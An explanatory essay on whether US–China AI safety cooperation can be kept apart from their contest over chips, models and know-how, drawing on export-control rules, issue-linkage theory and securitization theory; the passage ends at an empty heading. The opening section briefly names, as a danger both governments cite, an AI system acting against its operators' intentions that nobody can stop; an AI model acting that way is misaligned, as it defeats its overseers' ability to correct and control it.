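# Whether AI safety cooperation can be separated from the US–China contest over AI technology

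## What the rivalry is fought over and what a safety agreement would govern

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats its position as a matter of economic and military power. Their governments also say they share an interest in preventing AI disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped design, or a system that acts against its operators' intentions and that nobody can stop. AI safety cooperation means anything the two might do together about such dangers, from sharing test methods to accepting limits on what either may build. An agreement of this kind is difficult because it would deal with the same things each country tries to deny the other: advanced chips, AI models and the knowledge of how to make them.

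For example, on 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the coming meeting of Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies renting "super intelligence" chips in other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, noted that Trump left for Asia the same day. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was involved in both the dialogue and the restriction.

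The shared vocabulary alone is weak evidence of overlap, because an executive order has made "super intelligence" the US government's term for what everyone else calls artificial intelligence. An "SI chip" is therefore an AI chip. The overlap in substance is harder to dismiss, because companies use these chips to train the models that the dialogue is about.

### How chips, models and know-how combine

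A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. Starting from random values, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of fragments. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

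Chips matter so much because training a large AI model takes a vast number of operations. By a common rule of thumb, the main phase of training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights in use and *D* the number of text fragments. An illustrative model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A good AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice manages perhaps 40% of that, so one chip would need some 9,500 years. Fifty thousand chips working together would need about ten weeks. Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models, therefore depends largely on how many advanced chips a company can gather in its own data centres or rent in someone else's.

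Know-how determines how much a developer gets out of that compute. It includes the choice of data, the design of the model, the methods used in later rounds of training, and the engineering that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together when some of them fail every day. Better know-how can make up for fewer chips, up to a point.

The finished product is a file containing the model's weights. A developer can keep that file private and sell access to the model over the internet, or it can publish the file. Anyone can download, run and modify a model published this way, known as an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it.

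Keeping a model's weights private does not protect it completely, because a competitor can still copy some of its capabilities through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. US companies call it a distillation attack when it is done to a competitor's model without permission. Three major US developers have reported such attacks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The US government has accused China of conducting them. According to CSIS, chip restrictions limit China's ability to train frontier models independently,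 but distillation gives Chinese developers another way to get some of the same capabilities. With both in effect, CSIS measured the US lead (how long China's best models trail the best US ones) in months.

### US export controls at the end of 2026

An export control is a government rule that forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign users. The current US controls began on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described their first aim as strangling China's AI and supercomputing industries. It attributed their breadth to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the best commercial AI is always available to the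 army, so controls on the army alone would not work.

Washington has since loosened some of its controls and tightened others. In January 2026 it loosened them for the H200, a chip one tier below the best from the US company Nvidia. Officials had previously started from a presumption of refusing licences to sell such chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now decide case by case, provided the exporter meets a long list of conditions. The sale may not delay any US customer's order, and shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The exporter must name the chips' remote users in China and seven other places, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before the chips are exported.

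Even so, sales have been few. CSIS wrote in May that some Chinese firms reportedly had licences, but that no H200 chips had reportedly reached China because the Chinese Communist Party restricted purchases. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders" and confirmed that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

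The rule of November 2026 closes a different gap. US law had allowed a Chinese company that could not import a chip to rent time on the same chip in a country such as Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) attributes this to the Bureau of Industry and Security's position, held since 2009, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export because the hardware stays where it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get the chips themselves.

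The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, contains four provisions that matter here:

- **Data centres with Chinese customers.** Anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore with a parent company in Beijing counts as Chinese. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to keep them.
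- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of what the bureau considers a raised risk of diversion to China. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- **Identifying the user.** Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are, including indirect owners.
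- **Chip designers.** The rule also leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made by factories elsewhere.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's reading, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across data centres that work as one. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's specifications put the H200 at about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At the speeds assumed above, that many chips would need more than twelve years to train the illustrative model, so the rule covers far more than frontier training, including data centres where Chinese companies only run models at scale. It excludes recommender systems,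 the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media, but according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), only where the customer uses the capacity for nothing else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasons for the rule include the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct coordinated cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Several of these reasons could also appear in the preamble of a safety agreement, because experts on AI safety fear the same uses. The rule treats Chinese access to compute as the danger, whereas an agreement would have to treat China as a partner in containing the risk of such uses.

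Controls on models and know-how are much more limited. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, would have required licences for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule removed both the framework and the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster noted. (A June 2026 order on the models of one company, Anthropic, is a separate case.) Rules can do little to contain ideas once they are published, but the chip controls do cover the software and technical information that go with the chips. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* describes how Washington extended its restrictions from hardware to the flow of US capital and expertise to Chinese firms in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing.

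### China's own levers

China can restrict exports too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. When Washington tightened its chip controls in December 2024, Beijing quickly responded with controls on critical minerals for US military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). US officials still take the threat seriously. In June 2026, Bessent warned of retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

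Beijing can also refuse to buy what Washington is willing to sell. It has held back purchases of the H200, a chip Washington had hesitated to sell. This reserves a market for Chinese chipmakers but leaves Chinese AI companies with less compute in the meantime. EconoTimes reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the day after the November rule on rented compute came out.

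### Four kinds of safety measure

"Safety agreement" can mean anything from a seminar to a treaty, and people often disagree about whether one is possible because they mean different things by it. The measures can be grouped into four kinds, ordered here by how much a state gives up, from least to most.

*Exchange* means sharing knowledge about how to make AI safer. Bessent expected the new dialogue to include best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Each side chooses what to share and can stop sharing.

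*Notification* means telling the other side when something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, The Straits Times reported. The US had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan a few days earlier and had kept chip controls out of the conversation, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sending an alert is somewhat embarrassing for the sender and may hint at what its systems can do.

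*Testing* means a duty to examine models for dangerous abilities by an agreed standard, for example by checking before release whether a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The dialogue as Bessent described it does not create this duty, because comparing notes on tests does not require anyone to run them. A duty to test could delay a product, and each side would want some evidence that the other had run the tests.

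*Restraint* means not doing something one could do. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he insisted that this had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point about that particular promise, because it limits how armed forces use finished systems and leaves each country free to buy chips and train models as before. A ceiling on the compute that any developer may use in one training run would also be restraint, but it would directly limit what the two countries compete for. It would also require verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and the obvious things to check are the chips.

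So the extent of the overlap depends on the measure as well as the technology. For each part of the contested technology, the table lists the current restrictions and, in the last column, the ways an agreement might use that part. The two governments have agreed to very few of these uses.

| Contested technology | How the rivalry restricts it | How a safety agreement might use or limit it |
|---|---|---|
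| Chips | The United States licenses sales to China up to the level of the H200 and withholds better chips. It also requires licences for data centres abroad that rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, and for chips bound for five further countries. China holds back purchases of US chips and controls exports of minerals. | Inspectors could count chips, or read records from them, to verify what each side is training. A ceiling on compute would limit how many chips a developer may use for one model. |
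| Models | US developers keep their best weights private and try to stop distillation. Washington has dropped its general export category for weights. | Developers would test models before release and governments would report serious incidents. Stricter terms could limit the publication of weights or the military use of models. |
| Know-how | US rules limit the flow of capital, expertise and chip-related technical information to Chinese firms. | Experts would exchange test methods and safeguards. Each side would want to hold back whatever also helps to build a stronger model. |

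## Linking issues and keeping them apart: the theory

The US and China do not necessarily have to settle export rules and AI safety together, even though both can involve the same chips and models. States often cooperate on one issue while fighting over a closely related one. Since the 1970s, political scientists and economists have worked out when states gain or lose by linking issues, and most of their results hold whatever the issues are.

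*Linkage* means making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined it as a state making its actions on one issue contingent on what another state does in a different area. *Compartmentalization* is the opposite policy, in which two states deal with one issue on its own terms while their disputes on others continue. Economists also call this "ringfencing", which Vaaßen uses to mean keeping a separate agreement for each issue.

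Governments can link two issues or compartmentalize them, but whether the issues are *separable* depends on what the governments want. One issue is separable from another when what each side wants on the first does not depend on how the second turns out. Suppose a government prefers a hotline for AI incidents that is staffed around the clock to one staffed in office hours, and prefers either to none. If it ranks these options the same way whether or not it can buy advanced chips, the hotline is separable from the chip trade for that government. If it would want a hotline only while its own companies were ahead, the hotline is not separable from the technology contest.

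Economists often use a stricter condition. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, counts two policies as independent only if changing one does not alter the benefit of changing the other. A government that always prefers having a hotline, but values it twice as much when relations are bad, meets the looser condition but not Limão's.

Governments can link separable issues, and they can try to compartmentalize inseparable ones. The second is riskier, because the neglected connection may later give one side a reason to break the agreement. In 1964 the political scientist Ernst Haas argued that an international body's ability to solve problems depended largely on how separable its tasks were from "core issues related to national power and status", according to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005). European coal and steel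 did well by this measure, while UN peacekeeping did badly. AI as a whole would do badly too, since both governments treat it as a matter of national power. But Haas was concerned with tasks, and running an incident hotline is a much narrower task than governing AI.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

Haas's later article *Why Collaborate?* (1980) distinguishes two reasons why issues become tied. In tactical linkage, a state ties two issues together as a bargaining move, usually because it has more leverage on one than on the other. In substantive linkage, governments tie issues together because they have learned that one affects the other.

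*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) describes a clear case of tactical linkage. From 1969 to 1972, the Nixon administration wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States "voluntarily". Japan wanted Okinawa back, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. The administration got the limits by tying them to the island's return, although textile exports have no bearing on who should govern Okinawa. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to use the same tactic with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, even though all three threatened the same US industry and Washington had similar leverage over them.

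Musgrave attributes the difference to the president's control of the agenda. A president can put together a package that Congress and a foreign government must each accept or reject, and can also keep an issue out of it. Musgrave concludes that the power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to force it.

Limão uses cars as an example of a substantive tie between issues. A tariff on cars and an emissions standard for cars both change what cars cost, so a sensible government would consider them together. It has no such reason to consider whaling rules and car tariffs together.

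Substantive ties can change as knowledge does. Haas argued that when experts come to agree on what causes what, governments regroup their issues accordingly. Trachtman (2002) went further, calling every tie between trade and another issue "constructed", meaning that it results from a political decision. His example is a US refusal to trade with Myanmar until it meets standards on human rights or democracy. This seems right about Myanmar but less convincing about car emissions, because a government's emissions standard affects car prices even if the government leaves emissions out of its trade talks.

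### Gains from trading across issues

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most of the famous linkages of the 1970s looked like attempts by a country that was strong on one issue to get its way on others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they added that linkage can also benefit both sides. Suppose a fishing agreement would leave country A better off by 4 and country B worse off by 1, while an agreement on air routes would leave A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3. B would refuse the first on its own and A would refuse the second, but if they sign both, A gains 3 and B gains 2. Proposals to trade chips for safety commitments rely on the same logic.

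Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose, and examined what happens when they add or remove one. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, as it does for A and B. It can also destroy one. Suppose A insists on including a border settlement that would be worth 2 to A and cost B 5. The package would leave B worse off by 3, so B rejects it, and both lose the deal they could have made on fish and flights. Removing the border issue makes that deal possible again. Adding an issue can also let the stronger side take more, as Nixon did with Okinawa.

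Larger packages also take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, report that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, stressed these transaction costs. The climate talks combine emissions, finance, technology transfer and many other issues, and Jepsen, in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, describes the debate over whether this helps. Optimists expect package deals, while pessimists expect delegations to withhold information and to hold up progress on one issue until they get their way on another.

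### Pooled threats: a worked example

No court can make a great power keep its word, so a deal that benefits both sides lasts only if each side continues to find compliance worthwhile. Tying two deals together changes that calculation, because a state that breaks one can lose both. *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (McGinnis, 1986) shows that such ties can sustain cooperation that would not be rational on one issue alone. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) develops the theory for firms that meet in several markets. Two airlines that compete on many routes may keep fares high on all of them, because each knows that a price cut on one route could start a price war on the rest.

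The logic is easiest to see in a repeated game between two states that have an agreement. In every round, each state either keeps the agreement or cheats. While both keep it, each receives *C* per round. A state that cheats receives *T* in that round, which is more than *C*. The other state then stops cooperating for good, and from the next round on each receives only *P*, which is less than *C*. A gain in the next round is worth *d* times the same gain now, where *d* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience.

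Keeping the agreement forever is worth

*C* + *dC* + *d*²*C* + … = *C* / (1 − *d*).

Cheating now is worth

*T* + *dP* + *d*²*P* + … = *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*).

The state keeps the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives the condition

*d* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *P*).

So a state needs more patience when cheating pays more, and less when breakdown hurts more.

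Suppose the two states have a safety deal with *C* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, and a trade deal with *C* = 3, *T* = 8 and *P* = 1. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.) The safety deal can hold only if *d* ≥ 2/4 = 0.50. The trade deal is more tempting to break, so it can hold only if *d* ≥ 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

If the states tie the deals together, any breach ends both, so a state that plans to cheat on one may as well cheat on both. The payoffs therefore add up to *C* = 6, *T* = 13 and *P* = 2, and the tied deals hold only if *d* ≥ 7/11 ≈ 0.64.

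At *d* = 0.65, linking the two deals makes the trade deal hold. On its own, the trade deal is worth 8.57 to a state that keeps it and 9.86 to one that cheats, so it fails. The safety deal is worth 8.57 if kept and 6.86 if broken, so it holds. When the deals are linked, complying is worth 17.14 and cheating 16.71, because the 1.71 gained by keeping the safety deal is more than the 1.29 gained by cheating on trade.

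At *d* = 0.60, linking safety to trade destroys a safety deal that would have held alone. On safety, compliance is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, a surplus of 1.0. On trade, compliance is worth 7.5 and cheating 9.5, so that deal would fail on its own, and the safety surplus is too small to cover the shortfall of 2.0. When the two are linked, compliance is worth 15 and cheating 16, so both deals break down.

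| Patience | Kept separate | Tied, with no way to keep just one | Tied, but free to fall back on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | neither holds | neither holds | neither holds |
| 0.50 to 0.64 | safety holds | neither holds | safety holds |
| 0.64 to 0.71 | safety holds | both hold | both hold |
| above 0.71 | both hold | both hold | both hold |

The value of *d* depends on how long a round lasts as well as on a government's patience, so a value like 0.60 need not mean that the government is unusually impatient. A round ends when the other side can detect cheating and respond. If a government values next year at 90% of this year and cheating takes four years to discover, *d* is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it takes five years, *d* is about 0.59. With these payoffs, that extra year would turn a helpful tie into a harmful one.

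*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas 1998) illustrates the same pooling with firms. To collude, firms need a patience of at least 0.50 in one market and 0.707 in another where they discount the future more heavily. If they link the two markets, 0.618 is enough to collude in both.

### When a tie does harm

The loss at *d* = 0.60 arises only if the tie is rigid, meaning that the states cannot drop trade and keep the safety deal. If they could, they would use the joint threat where it helps and otherwise keep any deal that holds on its own. This is why Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket contact under demand fluctuations*, could summarise Bernheim and Whinston's result as showing that contact across markets "never hinders collusion and sometimes facilitates it".

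Negotiators make some ties between issues rigid. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call a requirement that agreements span several issues a "tie-in". An essay in the Illinois Law Review's online symposium on *Retooling Trade Agreements* describes such a rule in world trade talks, the single undertaking, under which governments agree on nothing until they agree on everything. A law or a public promise could have a similar effect if it barred a government from signing one deal without the other.

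Rigidly linking issues can also spread the damage from a mistake on one issue to the others. The worked example assumes that each state can see what the other did, which is doubtful for AI. Thomas considers two firms that cannot tell a rival's cheating from bad luck. In each of two markets there is a one-in-four chance of bad luck, and the firms respond to it as if to cheating. If they treat the markets separately, the chance that cooperation survives in both is 9/16, in only one 6/16, and in neither 1/16. If trouble in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that both survive is still 9/16, but the chance that neither does is 7/16, because cooperation can no longer survive in only one. For two rival states, cooperation in only one area might mean a safety channel that keeps working during a trade war.

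Thomas found that firms can do better with a more flexible response, treating a rival leniently when one market looks bad and punishing it harshly when both do. A firm that cheats in one market then risks harsh punishment if bad luck hits the other. But the flexible response has no advantage if bad luck is rare in both markets, because a firm that cheats in one can expect the other to look fine.

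Using a safety deal's surplus to support cooperation on trade can weaken the safety deal. This does not happen in the worked example, because the states either keep the deal or break it and could not have agreed to a stricter version. But real agreements can usually be more or less strict. Limão studied two countries that choose how far to cut tariffs and how strictly to tax pollution, and found that if the two policies are independent, linking them strengthens cooperation on one at the expense of the other. A government that uses its environmental agreement to enforce low tariffs has less threat left to enforce strict environmental rules.

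He found an exception when the policies are strategic complements, meaning that more of one raises the benefit of more of the other. A country then gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone, so a joint threat can support both lower tariffs and stricter environmental rules. In his model, this requires that pollution cross borders, governments care a good deal about it, and industries competing with imports have little political power.

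Such a model does not apply directly to AI, because it leaves out the possibility that restraint for the sake of safety may weaken a state in the rivalry.

A joint threat must also be believable. To punish a breach of the trade deal, the injured state has to give up the safety deal, and in the example it then loses 2 per round too. After a breach, both sides would have good reason to keep the safety deal and drop the threat. If both expect this, linking the deals deters neither. The problem is worst for dangers that both sides share, because the state that carries out the threat also exposes itself to the danger.

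### The same object, the same lever and the same forum

People may mean different things when they call two issues "linked". Two issues share an *object* if settlements on both would apply to the same thing. They share a *lever* if a state uses a threat or reward on one to get its way on the other. They share a *forum* if the same negotiators deal with both in the same talks.

Any of these can occur alone. Car tariffs and car emissions standards share an object even if trade and environment officials never meet and no one makes threats. When the US refuses to trade with Myanmar over human rights, it uses trade as a lever, but the two issues have no common object and no talks are needed. A visa agreement and a fisheries agreement approved at the same summit share only a forum.

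Whether issues share an object is not always obvious. Haas thought the Law of the Sea negotiators had packaged their issues prematurely, because ocean resources had little in common except being on or under the water. The 2011 blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* quotes this passage and calls it "really wrong".

In the worked example, a lever changes what happens after a breach but not the payoffs of each deal. A forum changes neither, unless a rule such as the single undertaking turns it into a lever. A shared object can change *C*, *T* and *P*, because what a state does under one deal alters what it gains or loses under the other.

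Governments can separate issues that share a forum by holding another meeting, as US officials did when they proposed the AI incident channel without discussing chip controls. When one issue could be used as a lever on another, they can decline to use it, as Nixon did with Taiwan, though each side has to trust the other to do the same. When issues involve a shared object, governments cannot separate them just by deciding to. They can only write an agreement that covers less of that object, for example by limiting how armies use finished AI models and leaving the supply of chips alone.

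When issues share an object, that is sometimes a reason to negotiate more of them together. Musgrave mentions nuclear warheads carried by submarines, bombers and ground-based missiles. The three are distinct but close substitutes, so a treaty that limited only one would give each side an incentive to build more of the others.

According to the overlap argument, AI safety cannot be separated from the US–China rivalry because a safety agreement would govern the same technology the two countries are competing over. Threats to withhold chips or minerals do not prove this, nor does a summit agenda that lists chips beside safety, and holding separate meetings does not refute it, because the argument is about what an agreement would govern rather than how the two governments negotiate.

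### Evidence from trade and alliances

Empirical studies have mostly tested levers and packages, with mixed results. In a review of these studies, Musgrave notes disagreement about how often states use linkage and whether it works. Tomz (2004), for instance, found little support for the idea that creditors make governments repay their debts by threatening their trade.

The evidence that linkage helps states reach agreements is better. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed US negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture between 1970 and 1999. Farm trade is hard to open because farmers lobby against it. Both Japan and Europe opened their markets further when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods in the same negotiation. Davis argues that a broader negotiation raises the stakes at home and that the institution makes the tie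 credible. Musgrave also cites work by Paul Poast, which found that tying security and economic issues together had substantial effects in European alliance and trade negotiations.

It is harder to test whether linked agreements last longer, because states may choose to link issues only with partners they already trust. Poast (2013) therefore studied buffer states, which lie between two warring or recently warring rivals, in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* Buffer states constantly risk invasion, which gives their allies strong reasons to abandon them, so they provide a hard test of whether a treaty can keep allies loyal.

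In laboratory experiments by Phillips and Mason (1992), which Limão discusses, connecting two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other, consistent with the theory's more pessimistic prediction.

None of this transfers easily to the United States and China. Davis studied trading partners whose common institution could hold them to a package deal, and the United States and China have no comparable body for AI. Musgrave's model assumes that the stronger state can give the weaker one something close to an ultimatum. In 1969 Japan depended on the United States for its defence and wanted it to return Japanese territory. China is less vulnerable to US pressure because it can refuse US chips and withhold minerals.

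## Securitization: treating AI as a national threat or as a common one

Theories of linkage explain which deals are possible given what governments want, but not why governments want it. They don't explain, for example, why US officials now treat a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia as a danger after years of treating it as a customer. Political scientists explain such changes with the theory of *securitization*, which means presenting something as a threat to survival so that people accept exceptional measures against it.

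### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in 1998. A speaker with some authority, such as a president, declares that something may not survive unless someone acts. The thing in danger, called the referent object, is most often a state. An audience whose consent the speaker needs, such as a legislature or the public, accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take measures that normal politics would rule out, such as confining people to their homes during an epidemic.

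The three scholars treat the declaration as an act as well as a description. In a passage that E-International Relations quotes, they compare it to "betting, giving a promise, naming a ship".

*Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), a forum post that applies the theory to AI, imagines a power plant in country A whose air pollution kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five people in B, bombing the launch site would seem plausible. The number of deaths clearly doesn't explain the difference. Hostile intent explains part of it, but people have also learned to treat missiles as a security threat and air pollution as a matter for environmental officials.

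### When humanity is the thing in danger

Early securitization theory concentrated on states, because states easily cast one another as threats and it is hard to win support for claims made on behalf of humanity. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver looked more closely at threats to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. They used the term *macrosecuritization* for presenting something as a threat of this kind.

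Humanity has no parliament that could accept a claim that a technology threatens everyone and order measures against it. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears therefore concluded that humanity's fate depends on the great powers. His dissertation, summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, asks why states repeatedly fail to act on dangers to everyone. Sears found two competing framings. One holds that a technology threatens humanity and that states should restrain themselves together, while the other, national framing holds that the danger is a rival getting ahead. When the national framing prevails among the great powers, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the technology.

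Sears named three things that influence which framing wins: how stable the distribution of power is, which domestic groups can sway the state, and what political leaders believe about the threat. His cases include the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Leading scientists and many politicians called for it. But Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of later research that builds on Sears.

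Deogin also lists partial successes on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. The main agreements on three of these (the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the ozone protocol of 1987) date from the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers does not always prevent action on a common danger.

The prediction for AI is that a national framing will displace the common one. Deogin argues that this is because each framing prioritizes a different referent object (the thing to be protected), and the measures for protecting them usually conflict. Defending a nation normally means building up strength, but defending humanity against a dangerous technology may mean holding back.

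### Washington's framing

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the US export controls, describes how specialists first proposed controlling compute to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 they kept the proposal but narrowed their focus to China, and the controls followed in October 2022.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in December 2025 the international network of such bodies also removed "safety" from its name. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) interprets these changes as a shift in framing, from a danger that everyone shares ("safety") to an advantage over someone else ("security"). That may be right about the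 direction of US policy, but the new US name contains neither word, so it shows only that "safety" had gone out of favour in Washington.

Policy documents show the turn to security more clearly. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026) judged in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two documents placed safety "firmly within a national security framework". The documents also promote evaluations of frontier models, which people worried about AI accidents have wanted for years. So treating AI safety as a matter of national security can lead to some safety measures, at least those a country can take alone.

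Trump's language is more plainly competitive. He has repeatedly declared that the nation leading in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). People outside government helped spread this view. Deogin found that *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

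### Beijing's framing

Beijing has also securitized AI, primarily for a domestic audience. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. China's long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology and the state's concern for regime security help make this claim persuasive. Zeng warned that the strategy could make policy more inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt China's AI industry.

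Bartley (2025) reports in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that local governments responded to the 2017 national AI plan by pursuing economic growth, often to the detriment of the central government's security goals. After US export bans cut off foreign supplies, central planners tightened their control over chips and computing. They could cite a real shortage, since China's self-sufficiency in semiconductors was estimated at 30% in 2024, against a target of 70% for 2025.

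Each country's framing of AI as a national threat has reinforced the other's. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma: what one state does to feel safer makes another feel less safe. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes one example. The success of ChatGPT made Beijing fear that it was losing the technological competition and that the chatbot threatened its ideology and the regime. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI and pushing its own developers to advance. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Washington.

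Chinese leaders publicly speak for humanity more often than US leaders do. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi posed questions that "we human beings" must answer, beginning with how to get along with thinking machines (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). Risk was one of the speech's four main points. Under it, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control and urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) connected the national security remark to US curbs on sharing technology. In the terms of securitization theory, Xi was accusing Washington of securitizing AI as a national threat while asking the audience to accept it as a threat to everyone.

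The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese official cannot signal a change of framing by swapping one for the other. The framing depends on who is in danger, and from what. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) describes smaller sessions at the Shanghai conference where assuring "security" meant working out how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Chinese state media have nevertheless treated safety itself as a possible threat to the nation. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The suspicion has some basis, since Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" on AI models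 and "roll those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked more generally whether security policy in humanity's name safeguards humanity or globalises power.

An essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, framed AI as both a common threat and a national one, and a Chinese state-run newspaper responded to the national framing. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development for safety reasons and wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip controls. ABC News reported that the newspaper, the *Global Times*, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

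### Allegations in both directions

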